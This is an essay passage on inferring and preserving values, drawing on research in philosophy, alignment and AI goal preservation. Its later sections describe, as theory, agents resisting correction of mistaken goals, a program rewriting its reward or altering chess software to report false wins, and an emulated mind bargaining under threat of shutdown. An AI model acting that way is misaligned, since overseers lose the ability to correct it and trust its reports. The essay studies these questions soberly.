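Watching Maria for longer would not settle what she values. If she accepts an offer to lock the cake away every afternoon, she looks weak-willed, but she could also be rational and enjoy locking up cake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour. So even an observer who knew what Maria would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function. Whatever the observer then did on her behalf, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function.

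### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule fails for inferring values from behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit Maria must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so the shortest program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone.

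Some silly explanations come very close to that minimum. In one, Maria wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour. In another, all she wants in any situation is to do whatever she does. Each adds only a few lines to the program for her behaviour. A realistic account would need far more, because it would have to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A search for the shortest program would therefore probably find the silly explanations first. It wouldn't rule out the perverse reading either, because adding two minus signs to a sensible account, one to the planner and one to the reward, is enough to produce it.

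Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single character stood for the realistic account. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic account is complex. Their evidence is that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for it in thousands of years of trying. The problem of the two minus signs would remain even if the realistic account were simple.

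An appendix to the paper considers drugs and brain surgery. Suppose Maria treats patients before an operation and trades shares after it. The surgeons may have forced her into behaviour that serves her real values badly. Or she may always have wanted to treat patients if nobody operated on her and to trade shares if somebody did, and have acted rationally throughout. A complete record of her behaviour would fit both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann think the second is very unlikely. They say someone has overridden a person's values if the person's later behaviour serves those values badly. But this definition also counts failing to make a person perfectly rational as overriding her values, and they admit they cannot yet express ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

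### Adding assumptions about people

An obvious reply is that nobody would take the perverse reading of Maria seriously. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call these assumptions normative because they include ideas about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman had already built programs that allowed for particular failings, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred people's failings and preferences together. To strongly favour the weak-willed reading of Maria, it might be enough to assume that people seldom choose what they like least, often give tomorrow too little weight, and are usually sincere when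 they express regret.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. In another example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to match his bet. If she wants money, she matches it because her cards are probably better than his. If she wants to please Bob by letting him win, she matches it because his confident manner suggests that his cards are better. Someone who could follow her reasoning could work out what she wanted from whether she relied on her cards or on his manner. With a real brain, though, they would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

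Muehlhauser and Helm hope that brain research could separate good evidence about values from bad. If the brain's goal-directed system is more consistent than the habits and inborn responses it competes with, researchers might be able to read a person's values from it directly. This would work quite well for the cake problem but seems riskier for kindness, because a description based only on Maria's deliberate planning could leave out whatever else draws her to a crying patient.

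Some mixture of these methods may well be good enough for ordinary people, but it would be less reliable for an upgraded Maria. The assumption that humans give tomorrow too little weight comes from observing unmodified humans, and it describes the planner, which the upgrade changes. After the implants, she might make hardly any mistakes, or make mistakes that nobody has made before. If her behaviour surprised her friends, they would know that something had changed, but not whether it was her mistakes or her wants.

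### Do language models solve the problem?

Large language models have weakened the case that human values are too complex to capture. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and others had treated it as hard to find a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. By then, anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently clever AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett's slightly different point was that people could now consult such a function, which nobody had managed to write by hand.

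Research on how well the models do this supports him. In 2023 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues reported that an older model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a philosopher. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The second study measured approval of advice rather than agreement with people's own verdicts, but both studies show that the models had learned a great deal about what people value without anyone giving them a list.

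Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) went beyond moral questions in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the theories psychologists had designed for the task.

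So the lack of a written list of values may matter less than it once seemed. Carlsmith adds that today's AIs learn concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives, although an AI could still understand honesty without being motivated by it. Maria, by contrast, already cares about her patients, and her friends want to know whether she will go on caring.

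A language model could help them a little. They could describe Maria's proposals to a model trained on ordinary people's judgements and ask whether people would approve. They could keep the model fixed while Maria changed, and it would probably detect the change if she became openly cruel. The model would be less useful if Maria wrote the descriptions herself, because she could learn which wording won approval. Approval also wouldn't mean much if her plans were too complicated for any ordinary person to judge.

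Predicting what would happen to Maria's motives in an altered brain is a different problem. Her engineers would need to know, for instance, whether stronger signals between two regions would weaken her pity but leave her curiosity intact. A model can predict people's choices very well without containing this information. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who are critical of Centaur, tested its memory for strings of digits. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256, so it had learned to predict many human choices without having one of the best-known limits of human memory. An engineer therefore couldn't alter part of Centaur and expect to learn what a similar change would do to Maria. A model trained on records of people before and after strokes, drugs and implants might do better, though hardly any of those people became much cleverer.

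## What would count as keeping the same values?

Even a complete record of how people changed after strokes, drugs and implants would not show which changes were for the worse. People's values shift when they learn things, fall in love, have children and grow old, and hardly anyone regards all of that as damage. To preserve Maria's values, her engineers would need a test that distinguishes growth from loss.

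We can try the possible tests on three imagined people. Daniel grew up without religion and converts at thirty, after two years of reading and arguing with a priest he respects. He leaves a well-paid job in advertising to run a night shelter. Ruth was a warm and attentive friend until a head injury, of a kind doctors have seen in real patients, left her indifferent to other people's distress. She says she used to waste her life on their problems. Maria, some years after her implants, finds her oldest friends dull. She is never rude to them, but she has stopped looking forward to their visits.

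Most people would say that Ruth has lost something important. They would probably accept Daniel's conversion as a change he was entitled to make, even if they think he is wrong about God. They might well disagree with each other about Maria. A useful test would match these judgements about Ruth and Daniel, and then help us decide about Maria. Five tests seem worth trying, with the results below.

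| Values survive if... | Daniel | Ruth | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person's preferences are the same | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| the underlying dispositions are the same | Probably kept | Lost | Depends on how one describes them |
| the earlier self would approve | Lost | Lost | Probably lost |
| the later self approves | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| an idealised self would approve | Depends on whether God exists | Depends on which Ruth one idealises | Depends on how one idealises her |

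### Comparing preferences and dispositions

Comparing preferences counts every change as a loss, even changes nobody minds. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If Fred learns that it is in box B, he will ask for box B instead, though he still wants the diamond. Comparing only what people want for its own sake would avoid this problem. But a parent who comes to love a child for its own sake, as in Bostrom's example, would still fail that test.

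The dispositions that produce preferences are a better guide to Daniel and Ruth. Daniel may always have wanted to find out what was true and live by it, and his reading gave that wish a new object. Ruth's tendency to feel for others has gone. With Maria, the answer depends on how her dispositions are described. She still enjoys conversation that challenges her, as she always has, but her friends no longer challenge her. Described that way, her dispositions have survived, and she could drop everyone she loves without losing any of them. If the disposition was to enjoy talking with Ahmed, it has gone. Almost anybody would pass this test if their dispositions were described generally enough, and most people would fail it within ten years if the descriptions were detailed enough.

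Dispositions can also survive an influence that ought to worry us. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who reads it remains as open to books as she was before. She would have called the novel brainwashing before reading it but now thinks it enlightened her, and her dispositions don't settle which view is right.

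### Asking the earlier or the later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals often fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to, and to regard him as somebody else if he loses his ideals. In middle age, he asks her to let him keep the land. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel bound by her promise, because she made it to the young man and the older one may have no power to release her.

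The story is persuasive partly because many readers like the young man's ideals. Suppose he had started as a proud landowner who made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and twenty years among the peasants had taught him pity. The promise would have the same form, but keeping it would mean siding with the worse man. Daniel at twenty might have signed a similar paper against religion. Russell Blackford makes the same point about societies in *Destiny and Desire* (2021). If our ancestors had foreseen how values would change, they might have prevented changes we are now glad of, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war.

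The earlier self also lacks information that only the change can supply. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change the standards by which they judge the result. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful but that no human could understand why. You can't imagine what it would be like, so you can't work out how much you would enjoy it. You also can't simply trust your friends, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

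The difficulty would remain even if Maria could put numbers on everything. Suppose that at forty she rates her present life at 10 and an upgraded life at 4, and that the upgraded Maria would rate them at 2 and 9. Each prefers her own life, and better information about the odds would not settle whose ratings to use. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person can take a weighted average of what her different selves want. If Maria gives her present self a weight of w and her upgraded self the rest, then

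present life = 10w + 2(1 − w)

upgraded life = 4w + 9(1 − w)

and she should stay as she is only if w is more than 7/13, or about 54 percent. But she still has to choose w, and to assume that both women's ratings are on the same scale. Paul's own suggestion is that people can choose such experiences for the sake of finding out what they are like and who they will become. That might be a good reason for Maria to try an upgrade, but it gives her patients no reason to expect that she will go on caring about them.

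Blackford replies that people often make transformative choices, such as having children, joining the army or training as doctors, and that most of us already value some openness to having our values change. He grants that radical enhancement is different because nobody has done it. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he compares a medical student, who has watched doctors and knows roughly what she is aspiring to, with a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would be more like the trip to Europe, at least for the first people to try it, so he recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing to take stock. This seems sensible, but people who had already been enhanced would be in the same position as the vampires, and Maria would have to decide how far to trust their enthusiasm.

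Approval by the later self is even weaker evidence that values have stayed the same, because nearly any change can produce it. Ruth, for example, approves of her change. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Disapproval would be more informative, so if the upgraded Maria said that something was missing, her friends should take her seriously.

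### Losing touch with old friends

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should refuse radical enhancement even if they would be glad of it afterwards. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement, up to about the level of the most capable people so far, but not improvements far beyond it. He illustrates his reasoning with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with "pod people" who have no emotions and are content. Agar doesn't claim that a pod person's life is bad, but he thinks humans who were offered the change should turn it down, even if they were sure they would be happy with it afterwards.

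Agar expects radical cognitive enhancement to have a milder version of this effect. If Maria upgrades and her husband does not, the interests they share will seem too simple to her, and she may relate to him somewhat as adults relate to children. If they both upgrade, he thinks their interests will probably develop in different directions. At forty, Maria badly wants to keep her memories, beliefs and attachments, but after upgrading she will care less about keeping them, so she can't rely on her later self to look after them. Agar concludes that she has a strong reason to refuse the upgrade, even if she would later find a partner who suited her better than her husband.

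The philosopher Ben Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, accepts part of this. He compares it with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have some reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even if we could make a better one from the pieces. Davies finds this view most convincing for relationships. Someone who would swap a friend for a stranger with more of the same good qualities has probably not understood friendship. He also thinks Agar relies unnecessarily on specifically human values. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and may have good reason to make that harder for her later self, even though a ruthless capitalist's values are human too.

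But Davies doubts Agar's predictions. A music lover might give up Bach for music too complex for us to imagine, but she would still love music, and so might her enhanced husband. Very clever people enjoy food, sport, sex and travel, and can share them with anyone. Some marriages keep their value when one partner develops dementia. Davies admits that this comparison is weak, because the person with dementia often needs the other's care and may not notice the gap between them. The gap between a radically enhanced person and her husband might also be larger than any that has ever existed between two people. He concludes that the risk to relationships counts against radical enhancement, but large benefits could outweigh it, and the benefits would be largest where the risk is most serious.

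Davies argues that gradual changes can be tragic too, even though couples who drift apart over many years often don't mind. In his example, a young couple, deeply in love, go into politics. Over time their marriage becomes an arrangement for impressing voters, and they come to see their early love as naive. No single step is a disaster, and neither of them regrets the outcome, but Davies thinks they would have had strong reasons to resist it if they had seen it coming.

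Agar also worries that enhancement might never stop. He accepts that growing up is "a bit tragic" because children lose things they love, but he thinks it would be unwise to take a "Peter Pan" pill that kept someone a child for ever. Growing up leads to adulthood, when people's interests are fairly stable, whereas a person who kept enhancing herself might never reach such a stage. Davies compares her to someone walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better with every step. She could walk for ever, but most people would pick a spot and be happy with it. He sees no reason why she must stop within the human range, as long as she stops somewhere. But his answer depends on her still wanting to stop, and an enhancement could change that too.

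Agar and Davies are mostly concerned with what Maria herself would lose, but anyone who has to rely on her needs to know whether she still cares what happens to them. A mother can find a toddler's conversation tedious and still put the child's welfare before her own, so Maria's boredom isn't good evidence that she has stopped caring what happens to her friends. Ruth has lost her concern for people, though she might still find them interesting. If Maria has kept that concern, the change in her is sad for her friends but not very frightening.

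### Is the attachment only a bias?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had reliable service and others a cheaper, less reliable one. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper one. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

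Bostrom and Ord test for the bias by reversing the question. Someone who thinks that making people more intelligent would do more harm than good should ask whether safely making them less intelligent would do more good than harm. Hardly anyone thinks it would. The objector must then believe that human intelligence is already at about the best possible level, and she should explain this coincidence. She might be able to, for example by pointing to the cost or danger of making a change.

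A second version of the test removes the appeal of keeping things as they are. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they have ever been. It would seem absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so anyone who opposes the same gain from deliberate enhancement should ask why they see the two cases differently.

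This is a good reply to people who think a cleverer population would be worse off, but it doesn't much weaken Agar's argument. He needs to claim only that Maria has reason to stay loyal to particular people, not that her intelligence at forty was ideal. Bostrom and Ord themselves set such attachments aside. In another experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90 percent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may just have become fond of what they had, which would not be a mistake, and people become much fonder of their friends than of such objects.

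The test also applies differently to values than to intelligence. It would be a surprising coincidence if our present level of intelligence were the best one, but we should expect our present values to look best to us, because we use them to do the judging. Someone who would refuse to become either more or less forgiving might be biased, or might be applying her standards consistently.

### An upgrade in imagination

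Idealised values are what a person would want with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning. They seem to avoid both the ignorance of the earlier self and the bias of the later one. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that most of them strongly shared.

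In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A, but his extrapolated wish is for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he hoped, he would be horrified that he had ever planned the murder, so Yudkowsky would not count it among Fred's extrapolated wishes.

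Yudkowsky expected such predictions to go wrong in several ways. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now, ranging from a wish he would agree with as soon as he heard the explanation to one he would find incomprehensible.

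Under the idealised test, a Daniel who knew more would presumably believe in God if God exists and not otherwise, so the engineers would have to settle that question before they could say whether he had grown. For Ruth, they would have to choose whether to start from her as she was before the injury or as she is now. If the earlier Ruth were better informed and thought faster, she would probably want her compassion back. The same improvements to the present Ruth might make her cleverer but just as cold, unless some part of her still wished to be different. To prefer the earlier Ruth as the starting point, the engineers must already think that the injury was a loss.

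Maria's case is worse, because idealising her means imagining her enhanced. Yudkowsky explicitly extends "think faster" to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power. An idealised Maria would therefore be radically enhanced, and might find her friends dull for the same reason the real Maria does. Before trusting her verdict, the engineers would have to know which imagined enhancements had left her values intact. But they wanted the test because they couldn't tell this about real enhancements.

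Yudkowsky proposed a partial safeguard. He would let very distant future selves warn people, but seldom let them give positive instructions. If there were an 80 percent chance that our incomprehensible future selves will value cheesecake enormously, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, when Maria could not explain her reasons to her friends, they could let her veto plans but not impose them. They would be fairly safe as long as doing nothing was safe, but in an epidemic, a Maria who had lost her compassion could do great harm with a veto.

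### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith doubts that each person has a single ideal self to consult. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, so one can't simply add knowledge and intelligence while leaving the values alone, as one could with a robot that had a line of code telling it to maximise paperclips. An idealising procedure has to turn this mixture into something coherent, and the result may depend on the order of events. The same person may end up with very different values if she reads the same books and meets the same people in a different order.

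To show how strange an ideal self might be, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He says the patterns are something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain them any better to a human. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe thinks that would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't see, or he may have gone wrong, and Carlsmith is not sure there is a fact about which is true.

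He considers three ways to pick the right procedure. Knowing the facts is not enough, because people could know everything about the world and still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things they care about. They could rely on their present opinions about procedures, but they are often torn about these too, and it would be odd if these were their only opinions that could not be mistaken. They also can't defer to their ideal self, because they don't know which ideal self to ask until they have chosen a procedure.

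One reply is that almost any reasonable way of reflecting would lead Maria to much the same conclusions. Carlsmith accepts that this might be true, but nobody has shown that it is. Another reply is that rough agreement among a person's ideal selves would be enough. Very few plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so a person can rule such things out without knowing which ideal self is the right one. This seems correct, and it might be enough to condemn what happened to Ruth. It would help much less with Maria, because her ideal selves could well disagree about how much time a brilliant woman should spend with old friends.

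Carlsmith thinks people can treat their ideal selves as advisers but must choose for themselves what to value. He says he would trust a patient, well-travelled ghost of himself, not much cleverer than he is, more readily than a galaxy-sized brain. A reader of his essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this method, which resembles the gradual approach to enhancement that Blackford recommends.

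### When values become easy to change

Small steps have their own weakness, because a person may approve of each step but reject the final result. Suppose each upgrade changes Maria's answers to a random 1 percent of moral questions, and she approves of every change. After 100 upgrades, only about 37 percent of her answers will never have changed (0.99^100). After 300, the figure is about 5 percent. The original Maria might reject nearly everything the final one stands for, even though each version endorsed the next.

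Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, fears that this could happen to humanity as a whole. He argues that inherited human nature has so far limited how much culture can change people's values, and that genetic engineering and implants would remove that limit. People could turn a passing craze for blue cheese into an inherited love of it, or permanently change how Machiavellian they are or how widely they extend moral concern. An AI that faithfully gave people what they wanted would help them make these changes and then serve their new wants. Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car that goes whichever way its own weathervane is pointing. He thinks there is about an even chance that values would drift so far that people today would no longer recognise them as human.

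Some readers have told Dearnaley that he worries too much. One argued that learning new facts should change only people's means, not their final ends, so a sensible AI would fix those ends in place. Dearnaley answered that people can't neatly sort their values into ends and means, and that they often want to change what they want. Many pay hundreds of dollars a month for a drug that makes them less hungry, and religious believers commonly try to have better desires. Another reader expected people's values to stabilize once they had removed the inconsistencies. That might be true if people changed their values only to make them more consistent, but Dearnaley points out that fashions don't change for that reason.

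He also thinks it would be presumptuous to fix today's values permanently, since they probably include prejudices that later generations would be right to drop. He tentatively suggests giving weight only to inborn values that could help a species survive by hunting and gathering with Stone Age tools. This would keep values within limits, but it would have odd results. If people edited psychopathy out of the human genome, he says, an AI might have to keep counting the wishes of the psychopaths who would otherwise have existed. Any change that implants made to Maria's values would be given no weight, even if it made her kinder. Someone who could never return to a Stone Age life also seems to have little reason to judge her values by how well they suit it.

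Brain emulation would allow a more direct check on slow drift. Engineers could keep an unaltered copy of Maria from the day of her scan and ask it about each proposed upgrade, so that they compared every result with the original Maria and not just with the previous version. The copy would probably notice if her successor had become as cold as Ruth. But like any earlier self, she might reject changes that she would have been right to welcome.

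## Would a mind that can change itself protect its values?

Maria might not need an unaltered copy to guard her values, because she would have her own reason to protect them. If she cares about her patients, she won't want to become somebody who doesn't, since that person would help fewer of them. Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals because future versions with other goals would not pursue them. The main argument for optimism about minds that can change themselves rests on this tendency. The argument works well for an agent that knows exactly what it wants and how every change would affect it, but Maria's knowledge of both is much less complete.

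### The pill Gandhi refuses

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He expects that if he swallows it he will later commit murders, and he thinks murders are bad, so he refuses. In general, an agent of this kind accepts a change to itself only if

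E[U(now) | change] ≥ E[U(now) | no change]

where U(now) scores outcomes by the agent's present goals, and E is the average over what might happen, weighted by probability. If Gandhi scores each murder as −1 and expects the pill to lead to ten of them, he compares −10 with 0. The later Gandhi might be delighted with his new life, but his delight counts only as far as the present Gandhi cares about it. Asking the earlier self was a poor test of whether a change is growth or loss. Here the earlier self's opinion only has to predict what the agent will choose.

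In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that nearly any sufficiently advanced AI would guard its goals in this way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he explains that an agent has a great deal to gain from improving itself, because a better algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but that a subtle change to its goals would last just as long. He therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely before altering anything, and to write down their goals clearly so that later versions can't misinterpret them.

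Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and thinks it may matter more to some agents than survival. A program that can copy itself, swap memories and download skills has little reason to keep any particular copy running, as long as some copy pursues its goals. He applies the argument only to final goals, since any sensible agent will change its plans when it learns something new.

Both allow exceptions. An agent might take on a new final goal, such as keeping its word, so that others who can see the change will make deals with it. It might change its goals because other people care what they are, or because it already wants to have different ones. It might also delete a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, to deter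 attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated one might accept a partial rewrite to avoid destruction.

Omohundro considers his exceptions rare for machines, but an emulated Maria could easily face some of them. Somebody else might own the hardware she runs on. If the owner threatened to switch her off unless she let engineers make her more obedient, she might agree so that a slightly altered Maria could still help her patients.

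### Which agents keep their goals?

The argument depends on how an agent scores the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of doing this. Its example is a very intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The program discovers a bug that would let it type a certain command instead of a move and rewrite its own goal so that every situation counts as perfect.

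Suppose honest play earns 0.6 per move on average, and the program gives each move nine-tenths of the weight of the one before. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so honest play is worth 6. After the rewrite, the program would score 10 by the new standard whatever it did, so it would play badly, earning only 0.1 per move by the old standard, or 1 in total.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have then, so it compares 10 with 6 and types the command. An ignorant agent uses its present goals but doesn't realise that the rewrite will affect how it plays. It compares 6 with 6 and has no preference, so it may wreck its goals by accident. A realistic agent uses its present goals and foresees how its later self will behave, so it compares 1 with 6 and makes a chess move.

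| Agent | Which goals it scores the future by | Whether it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour | What it does with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Makes no difference | Types it |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Might type it by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will make only changes to itself that are harmless by its original goals. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that such an agent has at least one best plan that leaves its goals unchanged. The newer proof covers all of the agent's best plans, even if it can make any change at any time. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

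People seem to be a mixture of all three. Somebody who takes heroin for the bliss behaves like the hedonistic agent. A graduate who joins a bank for two years, without wondering how working among bankers will change her ambitions, behaves like the ignorant one. Another graduate turns the job down because she is afraid she would come to like it. Nobody always reasons like that second graduate, although Maria would be safest if she did.

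Even a perfectly realistic agent would have faults. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, it would resist correction. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it would have reason to stop, because it would judge any new goals by its present ones and count the change as a loss. A woman who reasoned this way at twenty would still have a twenty-year-old's values. The proof also does not rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. A program built to maximize reward could keep its goal and alter the chess software to report wins that never happened. Similarly, Maria could keep caring about her patients but arrange to hear only good news about them.

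### Which goals are worth protecting?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Before an agent drops a goal, it has not yet failed to pursue it, and afterwards it has no reason to pursue it because the goal is no longer its own. They argue that an agent which gave up a goal would therefore not be making a mistake about means and ends. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals.

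In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with a simplified version of one of its examples. A woman wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire overnight and leave the wall half-painted. The critic argues that if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to press it to get one.

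The critic seems right about goals like Gandhi's. Gandhi wants people not to die, whether or not he will still care about it later. But not all wants are like that. If an upgrade would end Maria's enjoyment of crosswords, she might not mind, because she wants to do them only for as long as she enjoys them. Goal preservation gives her a strong reason to protect her concern for her patients, who would suffer if she lost it. It gives her a weaker reason to protect her pleasure in her friends' company, unless she also minds that they would be hurt. So if the argument works for her at all, it should give her the strongest reason to protect the motivations that other people most need her to keep.

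### Why people fit the argument badly

The inequality applies only to an agent with a utility function, U, and nobody has found one in a human being. Omohundro's self-improving agents would write theirs out, partly because inconsistent preferences waste resources. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without getting anywhere better. He expects the agents to find and remove such loops.

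Maria may well have loops too. She might put telling a dying man the truth ahead of comforting his wife, comforting the wife ahead of an hour's research, and, on a busy day, the research ahead of telling the man the truth. To break the loop she has to give up one of the three preferences, and the loop itself gives her no reason to choose one over another. Tidying up her values would therefore change them, even if she did it only to protect them. But she may not need to do it. Bostrom points out that an agent who doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving some inconsistent beliefs alone, and saves effort. The same may be true of preferences. A hospital doctor could live with her loops for decades, but an adviser to governments would meet many people with an interest in exploiting them.

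When a person's motives conflict, it is also unclear which of them should be used to judge a change. Suppose engineers offer Maria an implant that will stop other people's pain from distressing her. She may want it because she wishes to be a good doctor and it would keep her hand steadier in an emergency, but her pity makes her averse to it. If she decides on a calm afternoon, her wish to be a good doctor will probably outweigh her pity, and the implant will then weaken that pity.

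People also want some of their values to change. Bostrom lists this as an exception, but it is common among humans. He suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. This makes the values hard to protect, and a person who loses one can easily mistake the loss for a discovery about themselves.

Maria's most serious problem is that she can't foresee what an upgrade will do. Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep one's preferences from being able to keep them. An agent comes to want this fairly easily once it understands how its own workings affect the world. Succeeding takes skill at self-modification, perhaps a great deal of it, or enough caution to refuse any change whose effects are unclear. Gandhi could refuse the pill because he knew what it would do, but he might have taken it if he had been told it would improve his memory.

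Nor would a careful agent refuse every risky change. Suppose Maria does 100 units of good as she is and would do 150 after an upgrade that left her values intact. If the upgrade corrupted them, she would do 850 units of harm. With p as the chance of corruption, she should accept if

150(1 − p) − 850p ≥ 100

which means if p is at most 5 percent. At 4 percent, she would be right by her own lights to go ahead, and one Maria in twenty-five would come out corrupted. In an epidemic, with more lives to save, she might rightly accept a much larger risk. An agent can be entirely devoted to its goals and still gamble with them, so Maria's devotion to hers is no guarantee that they will survive.

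### Trusting a stronger reasoner

Suppose Maria tried to prove that her upgraded self would act well. She couldn't do it by working out everything the upgraded Maria would do, because she would already have to be as clever as the upgraded Maria. A beginner watching a chess champion can't predict the moves but can be fairly sure who will win. Similarly, an agent can try to establish that a smarter successor will pursue the right ends without knowing which actions it will take. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge.

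The natural method would be to check how the successor thinks. If it acts only on plans that it has proved safe, and its proofs are sound, then its plans are safe. But in 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this, which they named the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a consistent set of rules for proving things, rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic. Löb had shown in 1955 that

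if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

Suppose Maria and her successor both reason by T. To trust in advance the successor's proof that a certain plan is safe, Maria has to prove that if T proves the plan safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, she can do that only if she can already prove the plan safe herself, in which case she doesn't need the successor's proof. She also can't prove the same thing for all statements at once, because they include "0 = 1", and by the same theorem she could then prove that 0 = 1.

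She could vouch for a successor that used weaker rules than her own. That successor could vouch only for one with weaker rules still, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

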